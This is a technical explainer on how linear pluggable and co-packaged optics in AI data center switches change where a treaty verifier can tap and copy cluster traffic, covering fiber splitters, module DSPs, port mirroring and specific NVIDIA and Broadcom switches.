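# Co-packaged and linear-drive optics: where traffic in AI clusters can still be intercepted

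## How does data travel between AI chips, and where can it be copied?

Co-packaged optics and linear pluggable optics are two recent designs for the part of a network switch that converts electrical signals to light and back. In most data centers, a removable module in the switch's front panel does this, and the module has its own signal processor. Linear pluggable optics (LPO) keep the module but remove the signal processor. Co-packaged optics (CPO) replace the module with optics on or beside the package of the switch chip, the processor that forwards packets between ports. Both designs are mainly meant to save electric power, and Nowell and Roberts (2026), in *400G, 800G, and Terabit Pluggable Optics*, a talk for Cisco's customers, treat them as variants of one idea for doing so.

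Some proposals for checking international agreements on AI rely on copying the traffic inside a computing cluster, which is easiest to do at the fiber. Whether co-packaged and linear-drive optics prevent copying there depends on what they change in a conventional link.

### One packet, step by step

Large AI models do not fit on one chip. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su et al., 2026) estimates that the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, fill the memory of at least 13 H100s, which are NVIDIA accelerators (chips for the arithmetic of AI models). Meta trained the model on more than 16,000 H100s. Chips that share a model constantly exchange activations, the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next. In training, they also exchange gradients, which are used to correct the weights. If eight accelerators split the work of one layer over 8,192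 tokens and have one to two milliseconds to combine their results, each needs 235 to 470 gigabytes per second of bandwidth.

When an accelerator sends a block of gradients to an accelerator in another rack, the data first travels over short electrical wiring inside the server to a network card, which cuts it into packets. The card has to send those packets out over a handful of wires at, for example, 800 Gb/s. A circuit called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) converts data from the wide, slower paths inside the chip into a few very fast serial streams, called lanes, and does the reverse for incoming data. An 800 Gb/s port usually has eight lanes of 100 Gb/s or four of 200 Gb/s.

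Lanes this fast use PAM4, a signaling scheme with four amplitude levels instead of two, so each symbol carries two bits. A 200 Gb/s lane therefore needs only about 100 billion symbols a second. Because the levels are closer together, noise can more easily turn one into another. These links therefore add forward error correction, which sends extra bits that the receiver can use to correct errors.

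The lanes next cross a stretch of circuit board to the pluggable module, also called a transceiver. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) puts that stretch at 15 to 30 cm, long enough for copper to weaken and smear the signal badly. The module's digital signal processor (DSP) corrects the distortion, recovers the signal and sends it on with fresh timing. A modulator then encodes the signal in laser light as changes in brightness. This is where the packet first changes from electrical to optical form.

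The light enters a fiber cable. In a large hall, that cable often ends at a patch panel, a board of sockets from which a trunk cable runs to a second patch panel near the switch. A short cord covers the last few meters. At the switch, another module turns the light back into current with a photodiode, and its DSP cleans up the signal. Electrical lanes carry the signal across the board to the switch chip, whose SerDes reads it in. Inside the chip, the packet exists as ordinary digital data, and the chip reads its header to choose an output port. The packet then continues toward its destination through another SerDes, DSP, laser and fiber. At the far server, it passes through a photodiode, DSP and network card to the second accelerator's memory.

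With one switch on its path, the packet changes between electrical and optical form four times. Larger clusters add layers of switches. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of the reference design for its DGX SuperPOD clusters, traffic between groups of 72 servers goes up to a second layer of switches and back down. It passes through three switches and, if every hop is optical, four fibers, changing form eight times.

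### Fiber, connectors and decibels

Data centers use two kinds of fiber. Multimode fiber has a light-carrying core 50 micrometers wide and is cheap to connect to lasers. But light takes many paths through it, so the pulses spread out, which limits its reach to about 50 meters at 100 Gb/s per lane, according to NVIDIA's guide to its cables and transceivers. Single-mode fiber has a core 9 micrometers wide, and light takes only one path through it, so it can reach beyond two kilometers, but its modules cost more. Nowell and Roberts report that the coming Ethernet standard for 200 Gb/s lanes specifies only single-mode fiber, though work on a multimode version has begun.

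The usual plug is the MPO connector, which holds the ends of many fibers in one block. The MPO-12 type has twelve positions, and data center links use eight of them: four fibers for outgoing light and four for incoming, with one lane on each. NVIDIA's *800Gbps XDR (200G-PAM4) Transceivers, Copper Cables, and Fiber Parts List* includes a module that takes in eight electrical lanes of 200 Gb/s and sends them out as two groups of four, each through its own MPO-12 connector, over up to 500 meters. Other modules send four lanes down a single fiber in four colors of light, so a link needs two fibers instead of eight. Copying the traffic then takes fewer splitters, since each fiber needs its own.

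Engineers measure lost light in decibels (dB), defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the power that goes in divided by the power that comes out. A 3 dB loss leaves half the power, and a 10 dB loss leaves a tenth. Losses in a row add, so a fiber that loses 1.5 dB and a connector that loses 0.7 dB together lose 2.2 dB, which leaves 60% of the light. Every link has a link budget, the total loss it can suffer and still work. Connectors use up some of it, which is presumably why NVIDIA's cabling rules allow at most six on an 800 Gb/s Ethernet link and four on a 400 Gb/s one, counting those at the two modules. A part that diverts light for monitoring also uses up some of the budget.

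### The four networks of a cluster

The packet above crossed only one of a cluster's networks. Most descriptions distinguish four.

| Network | What it joins | What it carries | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend | Servers, users and the outside world | Prompts and answers, job scheduling, administrators' logins | Mostly fiber |
| Storage | Servers and file systems | Training data, model weights, checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) | Mostly fiber |
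| Scale-out | Servers and racks across the cluster | Gradients, and activations when a model spans several scale-up groups | Mostly fiber |
| Scale-up | Accelerators in one tightly coupled group, usually one rack | Activations and partial results, some gradients | Mostly copper |

Traffic between the data center and the outside world is called north-south and runs over the frontend, while traffic inside the building is called east-west. The boundaries are less clear in real buildings than in the table. The SuperPOD design has a separate storage fabric, whereas in NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a reference design for cloud providers, the frontend also carries storage traffic, which is its main use.

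Both designs also have an out-of-band management network, which connects to the control ports of servers and switches. It is easy to overlook because it is slow, with one 1 Gb/s port per compute tray in the cloud design. But *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya last updated in April 2026, estimates that 256 GPUs serving a chatbot send their users about 0.77 Gb/s in total. One management port could carry that, so anyone trying to monitor all traffic into and out of the machines has to cover this network too.

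Scale-up and scale-out networks differ most in speed. Patel and colleagues note that each GPU in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation has 7,200 Gb/s of scale-up bandwidth in each direction, nine times its 800 Gb/s of scale-out bandwidth. Optical modules for all of that scale-up bandwidth would cost too much and draw too much power, so the links are copper. At 200 Gb/s per lane, copper reaches two meters at best, which keeps a scale-up group within a rack or two. NVIDIA's current racks join 72 GPUs this way. Huawei's CloudMatrix384, however, uses optical links throughout its scale-up network, as Xu and colleagues point out, and Google's pods of TPUs, its own accelerators, use optics for part of theirs.

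The number of GPUs linked by copper determines which traffic travels over fiber. Meta served Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100s in two servers, so activations crossed between them. The same 16-way split would fit inside one 72-GPU rack, where the activations would stay on copper.

### Where a copy is possible

In work on verifying AI agreements, the prover is the party whose data center is under inspection, and the verifier is the party that checks the prover's declarations. Each distrusts the other in the threat model that nacicankaya uses. The prover may run forbidden work while appearing to comply, and the verifier may try to learn trade secrets. So it matters who controls the copying device at each point where someone could copy a packet.

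**The fiber.** A passive splitter is an unpowered glass part that sends a fixed share of the light in one fiber into a second one. The rest of the light continues to the normal receiver, while the second fiber leads to a capture device. Gigamon, which sells such taps, describes them as copying the optical signal at the physical layer, below any software. The splitter has no settings for the prover to change, and the verifier can own both it and the capture device. Patch panels are the natural place for a splitter because the fiber path already opens there. Active optical cables are harder to tap because their fibers are permanently bonded to the modules at both ends, leaving no connector to open. The prover can evade a splitter only by laying another cable around it, so the verifier has to inspect the cabling.

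**The electrical path at the module.** The signal runs over copper between the chip and the module. A tap can't passively split a copper lane at these speeds, so it has to digitize the signal and resend it. On the fastest lanes, nacicankaya writes, this takes processing that compensates for as much as 45 dB of loss, which leaves about one part in 30,000 of the signal's original power. Retimers, chips that restore a signal partway along a copper link, already do such processing and add roughly 60 nanoseconds each, but standard ones have no output for a copy, so their makers would have to add one. The DSP inside an optical module is another possible place to copy the signal. However, the switch manages its modules through a standard interface and operators can replace module firmware in the field, so the prover would control the copying unless the verifier supplied and sealed the modules.

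**The switch chip.** Most data center switches can mirror a port, meaning the chip sends a copy of chosen packets out of another port. The administrator can turn mirroring on or off with a few commands. According to NVIDIA's *SPAN and ERSPAN*, the manual for mirroring on its Ethernet switches, the administrator can also restrict the copy to certain addresses or cut each packet down to as little as four bytes. Recent models support four or eight mirror destinations per switch, depending on the mode, and the manual warns that "mirrored traffic is not guaranteed", since a congested mirror port drops packets. A speaker at SharkFest (2024), a conference for users of the packet analyzer Wireshark, said that packets generated by the switch itself do not always appear in the mirror. Mirroring is acceptable for debugging a network, but it lets the prover decide what the verifier's copy contains.

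Traffic can be copied at **the network card or the host**. A server can record its own traffic with ordinary packet-capture software, but this misses much of the traffic in AI clusters because the network card moves data straight into another machine's memory without involving the operating system. NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.2.1 (2025 LTS U1)* (2025) describes a special capture mode for this traffic and notes that it can slow the traffic down. Here too, the recorder runs on the prover's machine, under the prover's administrator account.

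A treaty verifier would have the same problem with the prover's logs. Servers, switches and schedulers keep detailed records of which jobs ran and when, and those records would be easy to hand over. But the prover configures every machine that writes them. It could leave a job out, or log a permitted job while the hardware runs another, and the log would still be internally consistent. A copy of the optical signal is made outside the prover's machines, so the prover would have to change or hide the traffic itself to defeat it, which is harder than editing a file. This is also why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that taps record random samples of what enters and leaves the accelerators, for comparison with the prover's declarations.

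The verifier can use the traffic without reading it. In nacicankaya's scheme, the tap records the time, the packet headers and a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. The prover keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes and demands the matching data, which go into a secure cluster for checking. To check that the tap leaks nothing else, the prover can put its own splitter on the tap's output and recompute every hash. The scheme requires the prover to reproduce or store what it sent, which is realistic for prompts and answers but much less so for the large volume of gradients and activations.

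Stock exchanges offer a partial precedent. The German exchange Deutsche Börse has disclosed that it runs dozens of capture devices on the links of traders who place their servers in its facilities, and those traders have good reasons to hide what they do. But the exchange controls the building where it captures the traffic. A treaty verifier would be working in a building the prover controls, and would have to confirm that the fibers it taps are the only ones that carry the work.

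## What do linear pluggable optics change in a link?

A linear pluggable module only converts an electrical signal to light, or light to an electrical signal. It is called linear because its output should follow the shape of its input as closely as possible. The switch and network chips handle the signal correction that a DSP does at each end of a conventional link.

### From chip to chip without a DSP

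At 100 Gb/s per lane, a PAM4 symbol lasts about 19 trillionths of a second. A copper trace weakens fast changes more than slow ones, so part of each symbol spills into the next on the way to the module, an effect called intersymbol interference. According to *Symbol Rate-Code Rate Trade-offs for IM/DD 200G/400G per Lane LPO Transceivers* (2026), the traces between the module and the host chip (the switch or network chip it serves) cause strong interference in LPO links, especially at 400 Gb/s per lane.

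The sending chip corrects for some of this in advance. Suppose the trace adds 20% of each symbol to the one after it. The chip's SerDes can subtract 20% of the previous symbol from each symbol before sending it. The trace then adds that 20% back, leaving an error of only 4% (20% of 20%) from the symbol two earlier. Real circuits use several such terms because traces smear each symbol over more than one neighbor. Host chips do this in conventional links too, but there the DSP at the end of the trace corrects the remaining error.

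In an LPO module, the signal goes straight to a driver, which amplifies it to the voltage the modulator needs. At the far end, a transimpedance amplifier turns the photodiode's weak current into a voltage strong enough to cross the second circuit board. *Linear Pluggable Optics* (Ramachandra and Rezaie, 2026) describes the DSP's former work as split between the switch chip, the driver and this amplifier, so the module still does a little shaping. The receiving SerDes does most of the rest. It filters out the remaining interference, recovers the sender's clock from the signal, and only then converts the signal back to bits by deciding which of the four levels each symbol had.

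A conventional link has three stretches: chip to DSP, DSP to DSP, and DSP to chip. Each DSP regenerates the signal, so distortion and timing errors do not build up across stretches. An LPO link is a single stretch, so all errors accumulate from end to end. Potì, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Optimization of Short Reach Optical Interconnects based on Direct Detection*, note that the host's filters must now compensate for the optics as well as the board, including the limited bandwidth and nonlinear behavior of the transmitter and receiver. Strong filtering also amplifies noise. Nowell and Roberts add that performance depends on the quality of every part in the chain and varies from port to port on the same switch.

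Linear pluggable modules work because they can use the signal correction that chip designers built into 100 Gb/s SerDes to drive copper cables.

The main error correction on these short links was already in the host chip, and it stays there when the DSP is removed. Cisco's (2026) data sheet for conventional 800G modules places forward error correction on the host and specifies an error rate before correction of 2.4 wrong bits in 10,000. The standard code works on blocks of 544 ten-bit groups, 30 of them redundant, and can repair up to 15 damaged groups in a block. Anyone who reads traffic from the fiber has to run the same decoder to get error-free packets, whether or not the link has a DSP.

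Some vendors keep the DSP only for the outgoing signal, which the module retimes, and leave the incoming signal to the host. These modules are called linear receive optics (LRO) or half-retimed optics, among other names. Because the transmitter is built to existing standards, Ramachandra and Rezaie expect them to reach further than LPO and to work with conventional modules at the other end. The power figures below are for modules with 200 Gb/s lanes and come from the chip supplier Semtech, as reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Semtech sets 200G LPO targets for data centre links*. The LPO figure is a target.

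| Module | Corrects the outgoing signal | Corrects the incoming signal | Traffic the module holds as recovered data | Power per module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (DSP) | Module | Module | Both directions | 23 to 25 W |
| Half-retimed (LRO) | Module | Host chip | Outgoing only | About 16 W |
| Linear (LPO) | Host chip | Host chip | None | About 10 W |

### How much power it saves

The DSP accounts for nearly half the power used by an 800G multimode module, according to Patel and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Their example cluster of about 18,000 GPUs, with two layers of switches, needs 18,432 modules of 800 Gb/s and 27,648 of 1.6 Tb/s. Each DSP draws 6 to 7 watts in the 800 Gb/s modules and 12 to 14 watts in the 1.6 Tb/s modules, so the DSPs in the back-end network alone draw about 480 kilowatts.

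LPO modules use much less power than conventional ones. Cisco lists a typical 14.2 watts for its conventional 800G module with a 500-meter reach, while Skylane Optics lists 7.5 watts for an LPO module of the same speed and reach, which is 47% less. Cisco claims a 50% cut for its own LPO module and 30% for a whole switch fitted with them. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) puts the saving at 25 to 50% per module, but notes that the host SerDes then needs its own signal processing, at 4.5 to 6 picojoules per bit. That is 3.6 to 4.8 watts for an 800 Gb/s port, though a conventional host chip would use part of this anyway.

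Savings for a cluster are much smaller. Patel and colleagues estimate that using LPO in the back-end network of a large cluster with three layers of switches would cut total transceiver power by 36% and total network power by 16%. The second figure seems to follow directly from the first, since transceivers account for 45% of network power in such a cluster, and 36% of 45% is 16%. If so, the estimate leaves out any extra power the switch chips would use. The whole network draws only about 9% of the cluster's power, so a 16% cut in network power saves about 1.4% of the total. An operator may well decide that this saving doesn't justify a link that is harder to tune and debug.

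### The specification, and the trouble at 200 Gb/s

With a DSP at each end of the fiber, a module maker and a switch maker can work almost independently. Without DSPs, the switch chip, board, module and fiber must all meet one shared set of limits. Fifty companies formed the LPO Multi-Source Agreement (MSA) group to specify those limits. Converge Digest's *LPO MSA Finalizes 100Gbps Per Lane Spec for 800G* (2025) reported in March 2025 that the group had completed its first specification, 100G-DR-LPO, which covers links of 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gb/s over single-mode fiber at 100 Gb/s per lane. It sets electrical and optical requirements for components, modules and whole systems, as Connector Supplier's *A Faster Future with Linear Pluggable Optics* explains. A second specification, 400G-FR4-LPO, followed in September 2025 and carries four lanes at different wavelengths over one pair of fibers,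 reaching at least 500 meters, according to Converge Digest's *ECOC25* (2025).

Vendors of 800G modules for 500-meter links differ on how much light the fiber path may lose. EdgeOptic's *MSA Compatible 800G-OSFP800L-500 OSFP Module* has an optical budget of 3 dB. Skylane Optics allows 4 dB of loss within a total budget of 7.8 dB. The other 3.8 dB covers the penalty for a distorted transmitter signal. Cisco's conventional DSP module allows 3 dB. On these figures, an LPO link tolerates about as much fiber loss as a DSP link, and anyone planning to insert a splitter would be prudent to assume 3 dB.

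The specifications for 200 Gb/s per lane are unfinished, and the difficulty is mostly electrical. According to Semtech, the Optical Internetworking Forum, which standardizes the electrical interfaces between chips and modules, is aiming for a linear specification that permits 22 dB of loss between the chips of a port, leaving about 0.6% of the signal's power. Mitchell reports that Semtech pairs this limit with a 3 dB optical budget and a reach of 500 meters. These are the goals of a company that sells the parts and helped found the MSA, and Semtech acknowledges that boards with high loss or strong reflections may still need a DSP in one or both directions. Nowell and Roberts expect operators to deploy half-retimed modules first at this speed. Ramachandra and Rezaie agree, because the first conventional 1.6 Tb/s modules needed more than 30 watts and a half-retimed one should stay below 20.

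### How widely operators use it

LPO modules were on sale throughout 2026, but most operators still used DSPs. Patel and colleagues wrote in January that LPO "has not yet taken off". Nowell and Roberts told Cisco's customers in February that most modules were retimed. Ramachandra and Rezaie wrote in March that adoption was limited because existing data centers had been designed for DSP modules. They also cited the market researcher Cignal AI, which judged that LPO at 100 Gb/s per lane had probably come too late to win more than a small share. None of these sources gives a count of modules shipped, so LPO's share can hardly be stated more precisely than "a small minority".

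Some vendors do support LPO. The module maker Eoptolink offers it in high volume, some Juniper switches accept it without hardware changes, and Cisco now sells an 800G version for a switch built on its own chip. But the timing is bad for these products. Nowell and Roberts show a forecast by the market researcher Dell'Oro in which most switch ports in AI back-end networks run at 1.6 Tb/s in 2027. Those ports use 200 Gb/s lanes, the speed at which LPO has the most trouble.

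Removable modules have strong backing whether or not LPO succeeds. *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (Optics & Photonics News, 2026) describes a format called XPO that more than 150 organizations are developing together. It fits up to four times as much bandwidth into the same front panel, and technicians can still swap the modules while the switch runs.

### What changes for someone copying the traffic

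An LPO module plugs into the same kind of front-panel slot as a conventional module, and a fiber cable plugs into the module. The LPO modules from Skylane Optics and EdgeOptic use the sixteen-fiber version of the MPO connector, as does one of Cisco's conventional 800G modules. The light is also similar, with Skylane Optics and Cisco both specifying an average launch power between -2.9 and 4 dBm (about 0.5 to 2.5 milliwatts) per lane. A verifier can therefore put a passive splitter in the same places as on a conventional link, including the patch panel.

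Linear pluggable optics (LPO) remove the option of copying data inside the module. In a conventional module, the DSP has to determine the value of each symbol before it can send the signal on, so the module holds a digital version of everything that passes through it. Nowell and Roberts list functions that depend on this, such as loopback (sending received data back to its source for a test) and counting errors on the way in and out. A manufacturer could in principle add an output that delivers a copy of the data. An LPO module has no digital data to copy, because the signal stays analog from the moment it leaves one host chip until the other host chip reads it. To restore the capture point, the manufacturer would have to put back the DSP, which would also bring back most of the power draw.

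Half-retimed modules fall between conventional and linear ones. Each recovers outgoing traffic as data, but not incoming traffic. A sealed capture module at one end of a link would record only what that end sends, so recording both directions would require one at each end. With conventional modules, a single capture module can record both directions.

This seems a modest loss for a treaty verifier, since copying traffic there would have required modules that the verifier supplied and sealed. The larger effect is that, with LPO, the traffic in a normal link exists as bits only in the prover's switch and network chips. A verifier who does not trust those chips has to get the traffic from the fiber, using its own equipment to turn the light into bits.

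The capture equipment may need to be better than on a conventional link, where the sender's DSP cleans and retimes the signal before it enters the fiber, so the splitter diverts light in good condition. On an LPO link, the light carries any distortion the sending chip failed to cancel, along with that chip's timing errors. The normal receiver can still read the signal because its host chip has a powerful SerDes. A capture card with a linear module and a weaker chip might fail to read the same light.

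A splitter also works in only one direction, so the capture device cannot signal the sender to adjust its output. This could matter more at 200 Gb/s, where the new Ethernet standard adds an optional procedure called optical link training, in which the two ends exchange information to tune the signal. The sender would then tune its signal for the prover's receiver, and the verifier's device would have to adapt to the result by itself.

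The simplest remedy would be a conventional DSP module on the capture device, and it might well be enough. Ramachandra and Rezaie report that Eoptolink claims its LPO modules fully meet the usual requirements at the standard test point where light leaves a transmitter. If that holds for LPO modules generally, an ordinary DSP receiver should be able to read them. But Nowell and Roberts treat LPO as a separate interface type and promise a working link only when the types at the two ends match, so anyone designing a tap would have to test the combination. If it failed, the verifier could buy the same model of switch that the prover uses and rely on its SerDes to correct the signal, but the capture device would be much more expensive.

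Research on faster links suggests that interception could become harder. Potì and colleagues study transmitters and receivers trained as a single system using machine learning. One such design gained up to 6 dB in their tests, and they note that the best waveform for a difficult channel may differ greatly from standard formats. *Symbol Rate-Code Rate Trade-offs for IM/DD 200G/400G per Lane LPO Transceivers* instead proposes combining more signal levels with stronger error correction to fit 200 and 400 Gb/s lanes through limited bandwidth. If operators adopted either approach, the verifier would need a better SerDes and also the prover's modulation format and error-correction code, or a copy of the trained receiver if the link was jointly trained. An agreement would have to oblige the prover to hand these over.

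## What do co-packaged switches move inside the box, and what fiber stays outside?

Co-packaged optics go further than LPO by removing the whole module from the switch. The signal turns into light a few millimeters from the switch chip, inside a closed chassis, but fiber outside the chassis can still be tapped. NVIDIA's first co-packaged switch, the Quantum-X Q3450, is the best example to examine because its manual is public and a cloud company now runs it at scale.

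### A packet's path through the Q3450

The Q3450 is a switch for InfiniBand, a network standard that competes with Ethernet in supercomputers and AI clusters. It has 144 ports of 800 Gb/s, and each port uses four lanes of 200 Gb/s in each direction. According to Patel and colleagues, it contains four switch chips that handle 28.8 Tb/s each. Six small optical assemblies surround each chip, and each assembly holds three optical engines of 1.6 Tb/s. That makes 18 engines per chip and 72 in the box.

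A packet from a server arrives as light at an MPO connector on the front panel. Behind the panel, fiber ribbons run through cassettes that keep the fibers in order, and carry the light to an engine beside one of the four chips. The engine's photodiode and amplifier turn the light into a voltage, which crosses a few millimeters of the package to the chip's SerDes. The chip then reads the header and picks an output port.

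For outgoing traffic, the SerDes drives a micro-ring modulator in an engine. The modulator is a tiny loop of silicon that lets through more or less light depending on the voltage across it. The light comes from 18 separate laser modules, each supplying eight ports, according to *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, the cloud company Lambda's account of installing the switch. Razdan, Traverso and Torza's *Co-Packaged Optics Integration for Hyperscale Networking* explains that designers keep the lasers out of the package because the switch chip would heat them and nobody could repair them there. The fibers from the laser modules carry steady light with no data on it, so a splitter on them would copy no traffic.

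The modulated light travels back through a ribbon and a cassette to the front panel, where it enters an ordinary single-mode fiber cable. One passage in NVIDIA's manual describes 72 MPO connectors on the panel with two ports each, while the specification table lists 144 connectors. Lambda, which has handled the switch, also counts 144. Either way, there are 144 ports with eight fibers each, so 1,152 fibers carry data through the front panel.

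### Why the signal processor can go

In a conventional switch, a 200 Gb/s lane can lose up to 22 dB between the chip and the module, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, leaving as little as about 0.6% of the signal's power. In a co-packaged switch it loses about 4 dB, leaving about 40%. The 18 dB difference is a factor of 63, which is evidently the source of NVIDIA's claim of 63 times better signal integrity.

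A long trace weakens the signal, which an amplifier can easily fix, but it also causes intersymbol interference, which is harder to correct. Over a few millimeters, the interference is mild enough for the switch chip's SerDes to correct, so the chip can drive the modulator and read the receiving amplifier with no DSP in between. LPO also removes the DSP but keeps the long trace, and Semtech's target for LPO at 200 Gb/s per lane allows the same 22 dB of loss. LPO therefore has trouble at this speed, while co-packaged switches already run at it.

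Patel and colleagues estimate that a conventional 800 Gb/s module draws 16 to 17 watts, while the Q3450's engines and lasers use 4 to 5 watts for the same bandwidth. In a cluster with three layers of switches, co-packaged optics would cut the network's power by 23% but the cluster's total by only 2%.

The engine is no more useful to the verifier than an LPO module, because it contains drivers, amplifiers and control logic but nothing that turns the signal back into bits. Patel and colleagues also describe possible later engines that would combine many slow parallel streams into a few fast lanes. Those engines would hold the traffic as bits, but inside a package that the prover operates.

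### Spectrum-X, Bailly, Davisson and near-packaged optics

NVIDIA's co-packaged Ethernet line, Spectrum-X Photonics, puts the engines closer to the chip and makes them harder to replace. Each switch package has 36 engines of 3.2 Tb/s, which NVIDIA solders to the substrate, the board inside the package. Only 32 work at any time, and the other four are spares because a technician can't swap a soldered engine. The fibers detach from the engines, which NVIDIA presents mainly as a manufacturing advantage because machines can attach the fibers at the last step.

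The SN6810 switch uses one such package and runs at 102.4 Tb/s, and the SN6800 uses four and runs at 409.6 Tb/s. NVIDIA's *Accelerated Ethernet Switching for AI and the Cloud* lists 128 MMC-12 connectors for the SN6810 and 512 for the SN6800. MMC-12 is a more compact relative of the MPO connector. The page also lists the SN6600, which has the same speed as the SN6810 but keeps 64 cages for pluggable modules, so customers can buy this generation of switch with either co-packaged or pluggable optics.

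Broadcom has been making co-packaged switches for longer. Its first, Humboldt, had optics for only half of its 25.6 Tb/s and electrical connections for the rest. The second, Bailly, is fully optical, with 51.2 Tb/s and eight engines that each carry 64 lanes of 100 Gb/s. Davisson, the third, doubles the total to 102.4 Tb/s with sixteen engines. Patel and colleagues note that co-packaged switches have either MPO connectors or single-fiber LC connectors on the front.

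Near-packaged optics falls between co-packaged and pluggable designs. The engine sits on its own substrate next to the chip package, usually in a socket, and a short stretch of copper connects the two. People use the term loosely. The Q3450's optical assemblies are detachable, so under a strict definition it would be near-packaged, and Patel and colleagues think the extra signal loss hardly matters. The distinction also matters little for copying traffic, since both designs send fiber from the engine to the front panel. A socket would let an operator replace a failed engine without scrapping the package.

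### What one tapped fiber yields

On the Q3450, the four lanes of each port go to four different switch chips, which Patel and colleagues call a multi-plane configuration. This lets each chip connect more ports. A 28.8 Tb/s chip can serve 36 ports of 800 Gb/s or 144 ports of 200 Gb/s, so four chips with one 200 Gb/s lane to every port together give 144 ports of 800 Gb/s. Traffic can get from any port to any other through any of the chips. Operators can build the same pattern from separate switches, but they then need cables that fan out to several boxes, or shuffle boxes that rearrange the fibers. The Q3450 rearranges them internally. Each engine belongs to one chip, so the fibers of one port come from engines beside all four chips and meet at the front connector.

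This wiring determines what a verifier can get from a single fiber. An ordinary 800 Gb/s Ethernet port connects all its lanes to one chip and spreads the data across them a few bits at a time, so each fiber carries fragments of many packets but no complete packet. A decoder needs all the lanes before it can even correct errors.

On the Q3450, each lane almost certainly carries whole packets, with the sender spreading packets rather than bits over the four lanes. If a chip received only part of each packet, it would lack a readable header and could not choose an output port without the other three chips. The chips have no capacity to exchange the pieces, because each one's 18 engines already use its full 28.8 Tb/s.

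NVIDIA does not state this outright, and some of its wording could suggest a single bonded link. The manual describes the ports as having a fixed width of four lanes, and NVIDIA's parts list for the Q3400, the pluggable version of the same switch, describes its four chips as operating together. However, Patel and colleagues calculate that three layers of Q3450s can join up to 746,496 GPUs. That number is correct only if each chip acts as a separate switch with 144 ports of 200 Gb/s.

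A verifier who taps one fiber of a Q3450 port would therefore get readable packets, about a quarter of what the port sends in that direction. They would be a poor sample, because the prover's network card decides which lane each packet takes, and a prover who knew which fiber had a splitter could keep forbidden traffic off it. Large transfers also spread over all four lanes, so one fiber wouldn't carry every piece needed to reassemble a block of gradients. A tap that has to withstand a determined prover should cover all four fibers in each direction.

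The other switches differ:

| Switch | Total speed | Switch chips | Working optical engines | What one tapped fiber carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Q3450 | 115.2 Tb/s | 4 | 72 of 1.6 Tb/s | Whole packets, about a quarter of the port's traffic |
| NVIDIA SN6810 | 102.4 Tb/s | 1 | 32 of 3.2 Tb/s | Fragments from an 800 Gb/s port, whole packets from a 200 Gb/s port |
| NVIDIA SN6800 | 409.6 Tb/s | 4 | 128 of 3.2 Tb/s | Whole packets, about a quarter of the port's traffic |
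| Broadcom Bailly | 51.2 Tb/s | 1 | 8 of 6.4 Tb/s | Everything a 400 Gb/s port sends, where four colors share the fiber |
| Broadcom Davisson | 102.4 Tb/s | 1 | 16 of 6.4 Tb/s | Probably fragments from an 800 Gb/s port |

The last column is an inference from how each switch connects lanes to chips. Bailly is the easiest to tap because the version Meta tested puts four lanes on one fiber in different colors, so a single splitter captures one direction of a port. The entry for Davisson assumes one lane per fiber, which Patel and colleagues expect of the next generation of co-packaged switches. None of this results from co-packaging itself, since the pluggable Q3400 also spreads its ports over four chips.

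### Before and after

Shainer (2025), in *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories*, a talk by NVIDIA's head of networking, draws the two signal paths side by side. In the co-packaged one, the front-panel cage, the transceiver and its DSP are gone, and light comes from two lasers per 1.6 Tb/s instead of eight. For someone who wants to copy traffic, the change looks like this:

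| Place | Conventional switch | Co-packaged switch |
|---|---|---|
| Switch chip | Port mirroring | Port mirroring |
| Copper from chip to optics | 15 to 30 cm, ending in a front-panel cage | A few millimeters inside the package |
| Optics at the switch | A module whose DSP holds the traffic as bits | An engine that handles only analog signals |
| Fiber inside the chassis | None | Ribbons and cassettes from the engines to the front panel |
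| Cable from the front panel to the next device | Present | Present |
| Module at the far end | In a server or another switch | In a server or a pluggable switch; none in a co-packaged switch |

For a treaty verifier, the main loss is the module cage, the one place where an outsider could insert a device between the chip and the fiber without opening the switch. The copper path and the module were never much use for verification.

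The new fiber inside the chassis is a poor substitute place to intercept traffic because it sits behind the prover's front panel in a liquid-cooled box. Patel and colleagues write that to replace a broken fiber connection there, a technician has to open the chassis, remove the broken part and thread a new one through the cassette without disturbing its neighbors. Adding splitters to 1,152 fibers in that space would mean redesigning the switch.

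Co-packaged switches still use an external fiber cable, the part that matters most to a verifier. NVIDIA's page on its co-packaged switches describes a fiber that "plugs directly into the switch". The manual's parts for Q3450 links include a 30-meter single-mode cable with an MPO-12 connector at each end, a type many pluggable modules also use. A verifier can open that path at the front panel, at the far end or at any patch panel in between.

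A fiber link from a co-packaged switch often still has a pluggable module at the far end. The manual lists an 800 Gb/s transceiver for the server's network card and a 1.6 Tb/s transceiver for links to a pluggable switch. NVIDIA rates both for up to 500 meters and labels them interoperable with co-packaged optics. A cable between two Q3450s has no pluggable module at either end.

Co-packaged optics remove pluggable transceivers only from the switches, although Lambda writes that they remove them "entirely". Lambda puts the number removed at roughly 655,000 for a cluster of 128,000 GPUs. In a network with three layers of switches, each GPU accounts for three cables, which have six ends, five of them at switches. If Lambda's 128,000 is a rounded 131,072, a common size, then five ends per GPU come to 655,360. The sixth end, in the server, still has a module, so more than 130,000 modules would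 remain. A verifier could still put a sealed capture module in any of those places.

### Fewer layers, fewer cables

A switch with more ports can join the same number of GPUs in fewer layers. In a network where every GPU can send at full speed at once, L layers of switches with k ports each can connect at most

2 × (k/2)^L

Two layers of 144-port switches can connect 10,368 GPUs, and NVIDIA gives the same figure for its pluggable 144-port switch. Two layers of 512-port SN6800 switches can connect 131,072.

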